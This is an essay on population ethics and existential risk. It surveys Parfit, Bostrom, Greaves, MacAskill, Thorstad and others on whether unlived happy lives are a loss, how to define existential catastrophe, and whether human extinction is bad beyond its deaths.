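In *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, Karnofsky's utilitarian side argues with his non-utilitarian side and points out that every new life has some chance of being terrible. If terrible lives count against creating people and happy lives count for nothing, then every birth risks a loss with no possible gain. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of becoming a flourishing civilization of 10¹⁸ people and a 1% chance of becoming an equally large dystopia. On this view, we should hope that humanity dies out first. Anyone who would accept these odds must think the flourishing civilization is at least one ninety-ninth as good as the dystopia is bad.

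Karnofsky's non-utilitarian side finds this conclusion unacceptable, but argues that the opposing view leads to one that seems just as bad. If happy lives add value without limit, a world with 10¹⁸ people in horrible suffering and enough mediocre lives could be better than a world of 10¹⁸ flourishing people. He complains of feeling "tricked/talked into seeing no alternative".

Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, tries to avoid the first conclusion without giving up the asymmetry. On his view, the suffering in a possible life gives us a reason that can require us not to create that life. The happiness in it can make creating the life permissible, but never required. Parents may therefore have a child who will be mostly happy and sometimes ill, even though they would not have wronged the child by not having it. This view concerns what we may do and leaves open whether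 the child's existence makes the world better.

### Parfit's wide principle

Parfit rejects the person-affecting argument's assumption that something can benefit a person only by being better for them than the alternative. Having friends is better than having none, but it is also good in itself. In the same way, a happy life can be good for the person who lives it, although never existing would not have been worse for them. Parfit calls this an existential benefit. He accepts that nobody misses out on it if the person never exists, but holds that a person who does exist has received it.

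This leads him to what he calls the Wide Principle, that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, whether or not the same people exist in both. Clare should wait because living to 80 would benefit her later child more than living to 40 would benefit her earlier one. The principle also explains why Sam's life would be bad, since fifty years of suffering is bad for the person who has it, even without comparing it with anything else.

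Parfit uses Sam's case against defenders of the asymmetry. Many of them agree that creating Sam would harm him, although he would not otherwise have been better off. By the same reasoning, they can't deny that a happy person benefits from existing merely because that person would not otherwise have been worse off. Parfit allows at most that our reasons to avoid harming people are stronger than our reasons to benefit them. This argument seems to me the most serious difficulty for anyone who thinks both that happiness is good and that creating it adds nothing.

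He also showed what happens if we compare outcomes by looking only at people who exist in both. In one outcome, Mary lives to 70 and Kate to 50. In a second, Kate lives to 60 and Ruth to 25. In a third, Ruth lives to 30 and Jill to 10. By this method, the second is better than the first because Kate gains ten years, and the third is better than the second because Ruth gains five. Yet the total number of years lived falls from 120 in the first outcome to 40 in the third.

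The view that more benefits are always better seems to lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than many excellent ones. Parfit responded by counting both the total benefit and the benefit to each person. He compared a million people at level 1,000 with a hundred billion at level 1. The larger population has a hundred times as much total welfare, but each person in it has a thousandth as much, and Parfit thought this mattered more. He admitted that if a greater total is in one way better, other arguments might still lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. His principle does imply that if everyone would be at level 100, it would be better for twice as many people to exist. On his view, happy lives that never begin are a loss, though not always as great as the total view says.

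### Whether possible people have claims

Parfit's principle is about the value of outcomes. Beard and Kaczmarek go further and argue that people who might exist can have a claim on us to create them. They are arguing against a form of contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a contractualist, argues that a principle allowing us not to create somebody can't burden that person, because they would never exist, and so nobody is in a position to object to it.

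Beard and Kaczmarek object that Finneron-Burns counts only burdens, when people also have an interest in receiving benefits. They argue that if we create a person with a good life, that person will be glad of it, and this gives us a reason to create them. The reason comes from the outcome in which the person exists, so we needn't imagine complaints from someone who doesn't. Finneron-Burns worries that if possible people could object to not being created, almost everything we do would be wrong, because almost everything prevents somebody from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that a claim to exist can be much weaker than the claims of people who already exist.

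Beard and Kaczmarek describe failing to create a happy person as a kind of harm, which is harder to accept than anything Parfit needed to claim. Parfit denied that never existing could be bad for anyone. Nagel's remark that the children Beethoven never had suffered no misfortune also applies here. It seems safer to say that there is a reason to create happy people than that we wrong them by not creating them. Beard and Kaczmarek don't think their own arguments could force a contractualist to agree with them.

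### Fission and the advantages of person-affecting views

Person-affecting views also have practical appeal. Thornley imagines a choice between two donations of $4,500. One would save a child from malaria and give them 70 more years of good life. The other would raise the probability that humanity survives the century by 10⁻¹⁶. If survival would lead to 10¹⁷ good lives of 70 years each, the second donation produces an expected 700 years of good life, ten times as many as the first. The most natural way to defend choosing the first is to say that years lived by people who need never exist don't count in the same way.

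The same response can look much worse in other cases. Suppose that everyone alive will have a wonderful life, but there will be no future generations unless you scratch your finger, which would hurt slightly. The stricter person-affecting views imply that you must not scratch it, however many wonderful lives would result.

Thornley's main argument uses an imaginary operation that would divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have her memories and character. Without the operation, Anna's life would have a welfare of 80. With it, she would have 70 before the split, and Lefty and Righty would each have 100 afterwards. Defenders of person-affecting views have to say whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose happiness, on those views, gives us no reason to create them.

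If they are extra, only Anna's drop from 80 to 70 counts against the alternative, and the stricter views forbid the operation. But the operation seems good for Anna. If only Lefty survived, she would wake up with a wonderful life ahead of her, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could make this worse. The stricter views would then forbid something good for everyone involved, even though they are supposed to be based on what is good for people.

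Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight doesn't help. Suppose Anna has 10 before the split, and Lefty and Righty each have 60 afterwards. At half weight the total is 70, which would mean we should not operate. But a split that gave Lefty 90 and Righty 10 would seem better for Anna than no split, because Lefty's life alone would bring her to 100. Giving them 60 each seems better still, because it is more equal and has a higher total.

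If Lefty and Righty count in full, the problems that person-affecting views were supposed to avoid come back. We could be required to split people with wonderful lives into so many successors that each has a life barely worth living. If people reproduced by splitting, we could also be required to give up nearly everything good in our lives for a tiny chance of a long future.

Defenders of person-affecting views can say that these results are less troubling than the originals, because the successors continue somebody's life and the split is good for the person who undergoes it. Thornley thinks this makes little difference, but admits that he has no further arguments about the case of sacrifice for a long future. The defenders are in a better position than he suggests, because they care precisely about whether a benefit goes to someone who exists anyway. Even if Thornley is right, he has removed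 some advantages of person-affecting views without showing directly that happy lives that never begin are a loss.

### The two planets

The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates the opposing intuition with a choice between two planets. One is empty, and you could fly there and create 1,000,000 happy beings. On the other, 1,000 beings are living in misery, and you could give them what they need to live happily. If there is time to visit only one, many people would help the miserable beings, although a thousand times as many could be happy on the empty planet.

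This difference between existing and possible individuals disappears when the individuals are miserable. Most people would rather see 1,000 existing beings go from happy to miserable than see 1,000,000 miserable beings created. It seems that possible suffering counts in full even though possible happiness counts for less.

The first choice is a challenge for the total view. If each rescued being goes from −50 to +10 and each new being would have +10, rescuing 1,000 beings adds 60,000 units of welfare, while creating 1,000,000 adds 10,000,000. The total view favours creation unless each rescued being gains more than a thousand times the welfare each new being would have.

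But someone can prefer rescue without thinking that creation is worthless. With the same numbers, rescue wins as long as the happiness of new beings counts for less than 0.6% as much as the welfare of existing ones. Even such a small weight would favour creation if the empty planet could hold billions instead of a million. To find out whether someone gives new happiness no weight at all, we have to ask what they would do when nothing competes with it. The Center also asks where you would go first if there were time for both trips. A person who helps the miserable beings and then flies on to the empty planet presumably thinks the second trip is worth making.

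One could also think that creation would produce the better outcome but that we should still rescue the miserable beings. Parfit describes Jack, who is 70 and about to die. We can either give him one more year or ensure that the next person born is Jane, who will live to 80, rather than Sally, who will live to 60. Parfit found it fairly plausible that we should save Jack, just as parents should save their own child rather than several strangers, even though Jane's twenty extra years would do more to make the outcome better. But he warned that if each generation favours itself in this way, the quality of life could fall a little each time, until together they have wrecked the Earth.

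## Whether a future that falls short of its best is a catastrophe

The empty planet in the last example could have held a million happy beings. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) does a similar calculation for the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It estimates how many lives go unlived because humanity settles the supercluster later rather than sooner.

### The cost of waiting

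His estimate uses three rough figures. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. With advanced technology, each star might power computers that perform 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could therefore support this many minds at once:

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer per second. Readers who doubt that a simulated person would be conscious can use his more cautious figure, which assumes 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

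The estimate assumes that settlement is possible and that no alien civilisation gets there first. It also assumes that the lives would be worth living, which Bostrom considered undemanding because people commonly think that even present lives are. A more controversial assumption is that a missing happy life is a loss, which supporters of the procreation asymmetry deny. Finally, a happy life has to count for about as much regardless of how many others like it exist and whether it takes place now or in a million years. Bostrom thought that one could relax these last two conditions somewhat. For example, if part of what makes a world good is its diversity, extra people may add less and less diversity, but the conclusion still holds as long as a large part of the value keeps growing with the population.

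Bostrom concluded that we should develop technology as safely as possible rather than as fast as possible. Faster development could bring settlement forward by only years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years. If the supercluster stays habitable for a billion years, a one-percentage-point increase in the probability that we ever settle it is worth 1% of that time, or ten million years of settlement. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

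A person-affecting utilitarian would calculate this differently. If nobody alive today will live to see the stars settled, each existing person would lose about forty years of life on average in a sudden extinction. Bostrom thought this would be a very large disaster, but in the same range as poverty and disease. He added that medical breakthroughs might let some existing people live long enough to benefit from settlement, and that putting the chance below 1% would be overconfident. A person-affecting utilitarian would then have to care about how soon settlement happens as well as about safety, because anyone who dies of old age first would miss out.

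Later writers typically use "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost through failed or flawed expansion, rather than through delay, according to the entry *Astronomical waste* on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively. In this sense, humanity could waste the stars by dying out or by surviving and doing too little with them.

### One name for extinction and disappointment

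Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk covers permanent losses of potential as well as extinction. It includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops most of the technology it could have had; flawed realisation, in which humanity develops the technology but uses it in a way that is dismal and impossible to correct; and futures that begin well but are later ruined. Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020), as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, because an extinct humanity has no potential left.

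Bostrom's figures show why someone who accepts the total view would group these outcomes together. In one scenario in his 2013 article, Earth's population stays at a billion for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. That is only a ten-millionth of 10²³, the number of biological people the supercluster could hold at once. If humanity could have filled the supercluster but stayed on Earth, the total view implies that it would have lost at least 99.99999% of what it would have lost by dying out immediately. Many people would hesitate to call a billion happy years on Earth a catastrophe, let alone one nearly as bad as extinction.

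### Definitions of existential catastrophe

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tests possible definitions of existential catastrophe against difficult cases. The simplest definition is human extinction. However, humanity will eventually die out because the universe will run out of usable energy, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes too early. Extinction also need not be a catastrophe if our descendants evolve into a different species, or if other beings with our intelligence and capacity for welfare replace us.

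Greaves therefore considers defining an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. This definition leaves out a nuclear war whose survivors never rise above subsistence, a permanent world dictatorship that makes most lives bleak, and climate change that permanently reduces how many people the Earth can support. We could include them by broadening the definition to anything about as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

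Greaves points out that this benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself very bad. Some people with person-affecting views might see little bad about extinction beyond the deaths. Some suffering-focused people think survival could be worse than extinction, and others think humans harm animals so much that the world would be better without us. If painless extinction were no worse than a toothache, a toothache would count as an existential catastrophe under this benchmark. People who hold these views may still want a word for events like a permanent dictatorship, but they need another benchmark. Greaves leaves open which one, and assumes for the rest of her paper that extinction would be enormously bad.

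#### Value lost after the fact

A catastrophe can also be defined as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by what the world would lose if humanity went painlessly extinct now.

Helping someone across the road slightly changes when people meet and have children. A century later, someone who would otherwise never have existed might set up a permanent dictatorship. Your help would then count as an existential catastrophe, which sounds odd. Greaves thinks we might accept this, since nobody could have predicted the result and refusing to help could just as easily have led to disaster. Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the drownings are part of a tsunami, wouldn't solve the problem. Most of the loss from extinction or a permanent dictatorship comes afterwards, so this would exclude the cases the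 definition is meant to cover.

#### Expected value lost

A definition in terms of expected value makes the road-crossing harmless. To find the expected value of the future, we multiply the value of each possible future by its probability and add up the results. Call the value of the future *V*, the event *C*, and immediate painless extinction *X*. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[*V*] − E[*V* given *C*] > α × (E[*V*] − E[*V* given *X*])

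where α is a large fraction, such as 50% or 90%. This formula makes the trouble with the extinction benchmark worse. If we expect humanity's future to be worse than extinction, the right-hand side is negative, so an event that changes nothing at all counts as an existential catastrophe.

Greaves's difficult case is a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent while its subjects still reasonably hope to overthrow it. If they find out, they will expect far less from the future. So if "given *C*" means "after learning that *C* has happened", their discovery is itself an existential catastrophe. Greaves would rather call it evidence of one. She prefers to ask what would happen if *C* occurred, without changing anything that *C* doesn't cause. The discovery doesn't make the dictatorship permanent, so on this reading it is not an existential catastrophe.

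Past events still pose a puzzle. If everyone has known about a permanent dictatorship since 2010, their expectations in 2023 already take it into account, so it no longer lowers them. One answer is to use the probabilities people had before the dictators took power. Another is to use objective chances, which a takeover can lower even if nobody knows about it. But Greaves finds it unclear whether these chances should come from biology, psychology, political science or some other field, and leans towards probabilities based on evidence.

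#### Potential lost

Bostrom and Ord use the term "potential", which could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects that if a dictatorship took over and had about a 1% chance of falling, the best future would still be possible. Humanity would then have lost no potential, yet the takeover would surely count as an existential catastrophe. "Potential" could also mean the value we should expect if humanity acts as well as it can. But a permanent dictatorship is bad largely because people will not act well, and this reading assumes that they will. Greaves concludes that the best reading makes potential equivalent to expected value.

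Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. This excludes an imaginary case in which a sadist creates more people this century than we would expect to live from 2200 onwards, and all of them live in unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, and after 2200 life returns to normal. Greaves would exclude the case because it is unrealistic and because the dangers people actually worry about lower welfare permanently. Requiring permanence may help direct attention to real dangers, but it would be a poor way to rank outcomes, since the sadist could reduce expected value as much as extinction would.

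### MacAskill's model

On Greaves's definition, a catastrophe makes the future much worse than we expected. But we might already expect a future far worse than it could be. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this is our situation. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, divides the problem in two. Surviving is the probability that we avoid a future of roughly zero value this century, for example through extinction. Flourishing is how good we should expect the future to be if we survive, as a fraction of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then

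surviving × flourishing

MacAskill illustrates this with a survival probability of 0.8 and a flourishing value of 0.1, which are close to his own views. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible future. If we eliminated every risk to survival but changed nothing else, it would rise to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. If we instead made sure that any future we survived to see was the best feasible one, it would rise to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. With a survival probability of 0.95 and a flourishing value of 0.05, the second gain would be 361 times the first.

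These ratios compare solving each problem completely, which nobody is likely to do. A note in the collected essays, *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), compares equal small improvements. With the original numbers, raising flourishing by one percentage point is worth 0.8% of the best feasible future, while raising the chance of survival by one point is worth 0.1%. The first improvement is eight times as valuable, so if it is more than eight times as hard to achieve, working on survival is the better choice.

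MacAskill gives two other reasons to work on flourishing. First, most people already have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe that could kill them and their families, but few have much reason to make the distant future excellent rather than merely good. Second, a world that only just escapes extinction is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable than one that was never in danger. The futures we save by preventing extinction may therefore be worse than average, which would make saving them less valuable than the simple multiplication suggests.

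He is less confident that we can do much about flourishing. He considers this the strongest argument against his view, and the reason he claims only that the two kinds of work are in the same range of importance. We have some evidence that a vaccine or a treaty makes people safer, but it is much harder to tell whether anything we do today will make people happier in a million years.

### Great futures as a narrow target

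Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a rich, peaceful future could fall far short of the best, though many people would expect it to come close. Their argument supports the low figure for flourishing. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, and compare reaching one to sailing to an uninhabited island. If the island is small, the ship probably won't reach it unless the crew know where it is and steer towards it. MacAskill also doubts that people in the future will steer well enough to reach a mostly great future.

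Their main example is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others. There is no war, the natural world has recovered, and animals suffer very little. But if a future's value grows with the number of happy people in it, this one might contain only a tiny fraction of the value possible, because a flourishing galaxy could be billions of times better than a flourishing solar system.

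Moorhouse and MacAskill list many other ways the future could lose most of its value. People might create vast numbers of conscious digital beings and treat them as property, or fill the universe with beings who feel constant bliss but have no friendships or knowledge. The second future might be excellent if bliss is all that matters, but it might be nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge matter too.

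They suggest treating a future's value as the product of many factors, so that one serious mistake can remove most of the value even if everything else goes well. With five factors, each scored from 0 to 1, a future that scores 1 on four of them and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.81 but a product of only 0.05. Even a future that scores 0.8 on all five has a product of about 0.33, which is too low to count as mostly great.

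Whether the target is narrow depends partly on what we value. Someone who mainly wants people to live the lives they choose may think that common-sense utopia is about as good as a future can get. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that it is surprisingly hard to find a plausible moral view that is so easy to satisfy. But the views they discuss also differ on where the target is. From some environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, widespread settlement of other stars might be a moral catastrophe, and the best outcome might be to leave most of the universe as a nature preserve. On the total view, doing so would waste nearly all the value the future could have. Working hard towards one view's ideal might therefore take us further from another's.

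MacAskill tries to avoid this by not aiming at any particular ideal. He wants us to reach what he calls "viatopia", in which existential risk is low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions after careful thought. This is reasonable if people can't agree on the best future. But it doesn't remove the disagreement, because a suffering-focused person might prefer to rule out some futures permanently rather than leave them open.

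Moorhouse and MacAskill define value using gambles. They use "eutopia" for a future with at least 90% of the best feasible value. Eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between eutopia and humanity's early extinction would be better than having the other future for certain. If common-sense utopia were worth only a tenth as much as eutopia, we should give it up for an 11% chance of eutopia and an 89% chance that humanity soon dies out. Most people would find this gamble appalling. Anyone who would refuse it, even after setting aside the deaths it would cause, must think common-sense utopia is worth more than a tenth of eutopia or reject this way of comparing gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that, given how they define value, their view does not seem intuitively obvious.

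### The lifeless planet and the choice of baseline

Knutsson would not call it a disaster if a planet stayed lifeless, or if the future held fewer happy people than it could have. He sees no moral problem with filling such a planet with happy people in an imaginary world with no other ills, as long as everyone involved agrees and nobody is at risk. But he thinks that settling space in the real world would take resources from people who are suffering now and put others at risk of suffering later.

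Part of this dispute is about what to compare a future with. The table below uses MacAskill's numbers, with the best feasible future at 100 and extinction at 0, which gives an expected value of 8. The −50 for a future of vast suffering is invented, and the value for extinction leaves out the deaths themselves.

| Future | Value | Compared with the best | Compared with expectations | Compared with zero |
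|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 100 | 0 | +92 | +100 |
| Ordinary survival | 10 | −90 | +2 | +10 |
| Extinction | 0 | −100 | −8 | 0 |
| Vast suffering | −50 | −150 | −58 | −50 |

If we compare every future with the best, ordinary survival is a catastrophe almost as great as extinction, even if everyone in it is far happier than people are today. Hardly anyone judges individual lives this way. A woman who lives happily to 90 might have lived happily for centuries with better medicine, but we wouldn't call her life a personal disaster. The standard can also change when nothing has happened to anyone. If physicists discovered that the best feasible future was ten times as good as we had thought, flourishing would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 in MacAskill's model, and the ratio of 36 would rise to 396. We would have more to gain, but it would be strange to say that a catastrophe had become worse.

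If we compare every future with zero, falling short of the best can't by itself make a future a catastrophe. Suppose a thriving civilisation slowly and painlessly declines until everyone born into it has a life barely worth living, and it stays that way for a million years. Nobody's life is bad, so the result is still above zero. The non-identity problem also makes it hard to say that later generations are worse off. Knutsson can accept that this decline is not a catastrophe, since he doubts that positive welfare exists. People who think happiness is good will probably feel that something has gone terribly wrong.

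Comparing futures with what we expected seems closer to how people ordinarily use the word "catastrophe". Ordinary survival is then a mild success, while extinction and vast suffering are losses. But whether something counts as a catastrophe then depends on how pessimistic we were. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship is worth 10. If we thought they were equally likely, the expected value was 55, and the dictatorship loses 45, or about 82% of it. If we were already 99% sure of the dictatorship, the expected value was 10.9, and the loss is only 0.9, or about 8%. With Greaves's α at 50%, the dictatorship is an existential catastrophe in the first case but not in the second. It seems implausible that a dictatorship would stop being a catastrophe because everybody expected it.

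Greaves discusses a concept that allows a position between Knutsson's and MacAskill's, the "existential eucatastrophe". Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested this term for an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad, such as, perhaps, successfully settling space. Greaves notes that we might count settling space as a eucatastrophe without counting the failure to do so as a catastrophe, because never settling space isn't really an event. Someone could then agree with Knutsson that the bare planet is no disaster and still think it would be wonderful to fill it.

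The choice of baseline doesn't affect how much better one future is than another. In every column of the table, the best feasible future is 90 points above ordinary survival. If those numbers are right, that gap matters whether or not we call it a catastrophe. Our choice of label also doesn't settle whether missing happiness makes an outcome worse.

### How large the loss could be

Even someone who accepts the total view can doubt the enormous estimates of the value of reducing existential risk. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, broadly assumes the total view and argues that the usual estimates are far too high. His main target is Bostrom's claim about a future in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, saves 10⁸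 lives on average.

Thorstad objects that 10⁻⁸ is a larger probability than it seems. Humanity has to survive ten million centuries to produce all those lives, and it faces some risk in each century. If the risk per century is *r*, the probability of surviving them all is (1 − *r*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. For this to reach even 10⁻⁸, *r* has to be below roughly two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put the figure for this century at 15–20%, about a hundred thousand times higher. We may be able to make our own century safer, but we probably can't do much about the risks people will face in a million years.

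Risks in later centuries also reduce how many lives we should expect. If the risk *r* stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to complete only about four more centuries, because (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* is 4 when *r* is 0.2. Thorstad recalculated several estimates on this basis.

| Scenario | Original estimate | 20% risk per century | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, one billion people | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
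| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

The figures in the last two rows are still huge, but they are too high because they are based on a population spread evenly over time, as if humanity had already filled the Solar System or the galaxy. A species with a 20% risk of extinction each century would be very unlikely to last long enough to fill either.

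Thorstad also doubts that people would fill the available space. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in many rich countries the figure has for decades been too low to keep the population steady. One projection he cites, by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, implies that only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at about 1.66 children per woman. Forecasts that far ahead are very uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that the population will always be as large as resources allow.

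Thorstad made a similar correction to a model by Christian Tarsney, in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, spending a million dollars to reduce extinction risk does more good than spending it on global health if the later extinction risk is below about 1.34% per century. He assumed that settlers would spend a thousand years developing each planet before moving five light-years to the next, which lowers the threshold to about 0.145% per century.

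The weakest part of Thorstad's case is the assumption that risk stays constant. He mentions the hypothesis that risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a low level, but mostly leaves it aside. Even a small probability that this hypothesis is true can make the expected number of future lives very large. For example, a 1% chance that humanity soon becomes almost perfectly safe and goes on to live all 10¹⁶ lives on Earth contributes 10¹⁴ expected lives, about 25,000 times the figure in the table for a constant risk of 20%.

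Thorstad's criticism affects MacAskill's argument less directly. The ratio of 36 compares shares of the best feasible future, so it stays the same if that future is smaller but both shares are unchanged. High risks in later centuries could even raise the ratio, because MacAskill's figure for survival covers only this century, and any later extinction lowers the figure for flourishing. But a smaller future means fewer people would benefit. If humanity can expect only four more centuries with a billion people alive at a time, a better society would improve about four billion future lives rather than 10¹⁶, and it would be much less obvious that improving them should take priority over helping people who are suffering now.

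## Extinction: the deaths and the missing future

If everyone died tomorrow, about eight billion lives would end early and no more people would be born. Almost everybody agrees that the deaths would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about whether the absence of future people would make extinction even worse.

The difference between going extinct and being extinct resembles the difference between dying and being dead. Someone can fear a painful death without minding no longer existing. Similarly, someone can dread a war that kills everyone without minding an Earth with no people on it.

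A species can also go extinct without any killing. If everybody freely stopped having children today, the last people would die of old age in about 120 years, leaving nobody on Earth, just as after the war. Anyone who thinks this would be a tragedy, even if it made nobody unhappy, must think something about being extinct is bad. *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?* (2014) focuses on extinction that happens because people stop reproducing, and argues that moral philosophers have not yet given a promising explanation of why it would be wrong.

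### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater.

Deaths alone can't explain his answer. With today's population, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people and leave 80 million alive. The total war would kill those 80 million as well. If only deaths count, the step from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as bad as the step from there to extinction. Parfit's conclusion depends on what the survivors would have made possible:

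1. If some people survive, humanity will probably recover and last for a very long time.
2. The lives in that future would, on balance, be good.
3. The absence of good lives makes an outcome worse, even if nobody is left to miss them.

In support of the first premise, Parfit pointed out that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, while the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years. The astronomer Carl Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, had already put a number on the missing lives. New research suggested that a nuclear war could darken and cool the planet enough to threaten everyone on it. Some people thought that the death of everyone would be only about ten times as bad as the death of several hundred million. Sagan replied that they were leaving out future generations. If the population stays at about five billion, people live for a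 century, and humanity lasts ten million years, as successful species typically do, the number of people still to come is

5 × 10⁹ × (10⁷ ÷ 10²) = 5 × 10¹⁴

or 500 trillion. By this measure, he wrote, the stakes are a million times greater for extinction than for a war that kills hundreds of millions.

A much weaker version of the first premise would still support Parfit. With Thorstad's 20% risk of extinction per century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries. At eight billion lives per century, that is 32 billion people, four times as many as would die in the total war. A greater worry is that the 80 million survivors might never rebuild, in which case the difference in badness between the two wars would be smaller than Parfit thought.

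But a large number of future people does not by itself make extinction bad. If most of those 500 trillion people would be miserable, their number is a reason to hope they never exist. And if the absence of happy lives is no loss, the number does not make extinction any worse.

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, had reached a similar conclusion in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) without imagining a war. He saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everyone refused to have children. One person's celibacy makes little difference while others are raising families, but if everyone is celibate, all the happiness of later generations is lost.

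### Three positions

Torres sorts views about human extinction into three groups. The equivalence view holds that extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and deaths involved in going extinct. The further-loss view holds that being extinct is an additional loss. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

Suppose a catastrophe kills more and more people over a week. Supporters of all three positions can agree that things get worse with each death. They disagree about what happens when the last person dies. On the equivalence view, things stop getting worse. On the further-loss view, things suddenly become much worse, because the whole future is lost. On the pro-extinctionist view, things start to improve, because there will be no more human misery.

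| Position | Instant, painless death of everyone | Violent extinction | Voluntary childlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Bad only if death harms those who die | Terrible, because of the suffering and deaths | Not bad if nobody suffers |
| Further loss | Very bad, mainly because of the missing future | Even worse, because of the added suffering | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinction | The deaths may be bad, but the empty world is better | A terrible process followed by a better state | Better than continuing |

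Whether painless extinction would be bad on the equivalence view depends on whether death is bad for the person who dies. An Epicurean who holds this view would have to say that nothing bad would happen if everyone died instantly in their sleep tonight. On the deprivation account, those deaths would be a disaster for eight billion people.

Torres largely accepts the equivalence view and still considers a violent extinction unimaginably terrible. Such an extinction might also cause suffering that smaller disasters don't. People in hard times comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world, and people facing extinction would lose that comfort. The last survivor might be terribly lonely, like the narrator of Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826). Even voluntary extinction could be hard on the last generation, who would grow old with nobody younger to look after them.

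### What extinction consists of

Knutsson divides extinction into the deaths, the missing positive value and any impersonal loss. Supporters of the equivalence view count only the deaths and the suffering involved.

The number of deaths in an extinction varies enormously. The passenger pigeon went extinct in 1914 with a single death, when the last one, Martha, died in a Cincinnati zoo, whereas a war that ended humanity would kill billions. Knutsson thinks we should treat the deaths in an involuntary extinction roughly like any other mass death. If we could prevent more deaths by working on something else, focusing on extinction would save fewer lives. He also notes that nobody would be left to mourn, so each death would in this respect cause less suffering than an ordinary one.

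More controversially, he suggests that the number of deaths if everyone died might not be so different from usual, because so many animals of all species die all the time. This comparison will persuade only readers who are willing to count the deaths of animals such as fish alongside those of people.

The missing future could be a much greater loss than the deaths. Using Bostrom's rough figure of forty years lost per person, a sudden extinction today would take 320 billion years of life from existing people. Sagan's 500 trillion future people, living a century each, would have had 5 × 10¹⁶ years, about 156,000 times as many. Even if a year of happy life that never begins counts for only a hundredth as much as a year taken from someone alive, the missing future is about 1,560 times as great a loss as the deaths. If the future would have lasted only four more centuries, it would be a tenth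 as great a loss as the deaths. People who give missing lives a small weight therefore need to know how long the future would be. On the equivalence view, its length doesn't matter because missing lives have no weight.

Knutsson doubts that anything but the deaths and suffering counts, but separating them from the missing future is also useful to his opponents. Parfit could accept this division and disagree only about how bad each part is.

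### Complaints from people who exist

Narveson, who was a utilitarian, applied his neutrality about making happy people to the whole species. If one couple's decision to stay childless leaves no child worse off, the same is true when every couple makes that choice. He concluded that we have no obligation to keep humanity going. On his view, any duty to have children must come from effects on other people, such as those who would need care in old age.

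Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion without utilitarianism. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), she considers four reasons why it might be wrong:

- Millions of people would never be born.
- Rational life and civilisation would disappear.
- Existing people would suffer pain or death.
- Existing people would suffer psychological traumas.

Under her contractualism, people can reject a principle only because of the burden it places on someone. She therefore accepts only the pain, deaths and traumas as reasons against extinction, since people who never exist bear no burden and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a burden on any individual. On this view, if a principle allowing extinction imposed no unwanted harm on anyone alive, nobody could reasonably reject it, and extinction would not be wrong.

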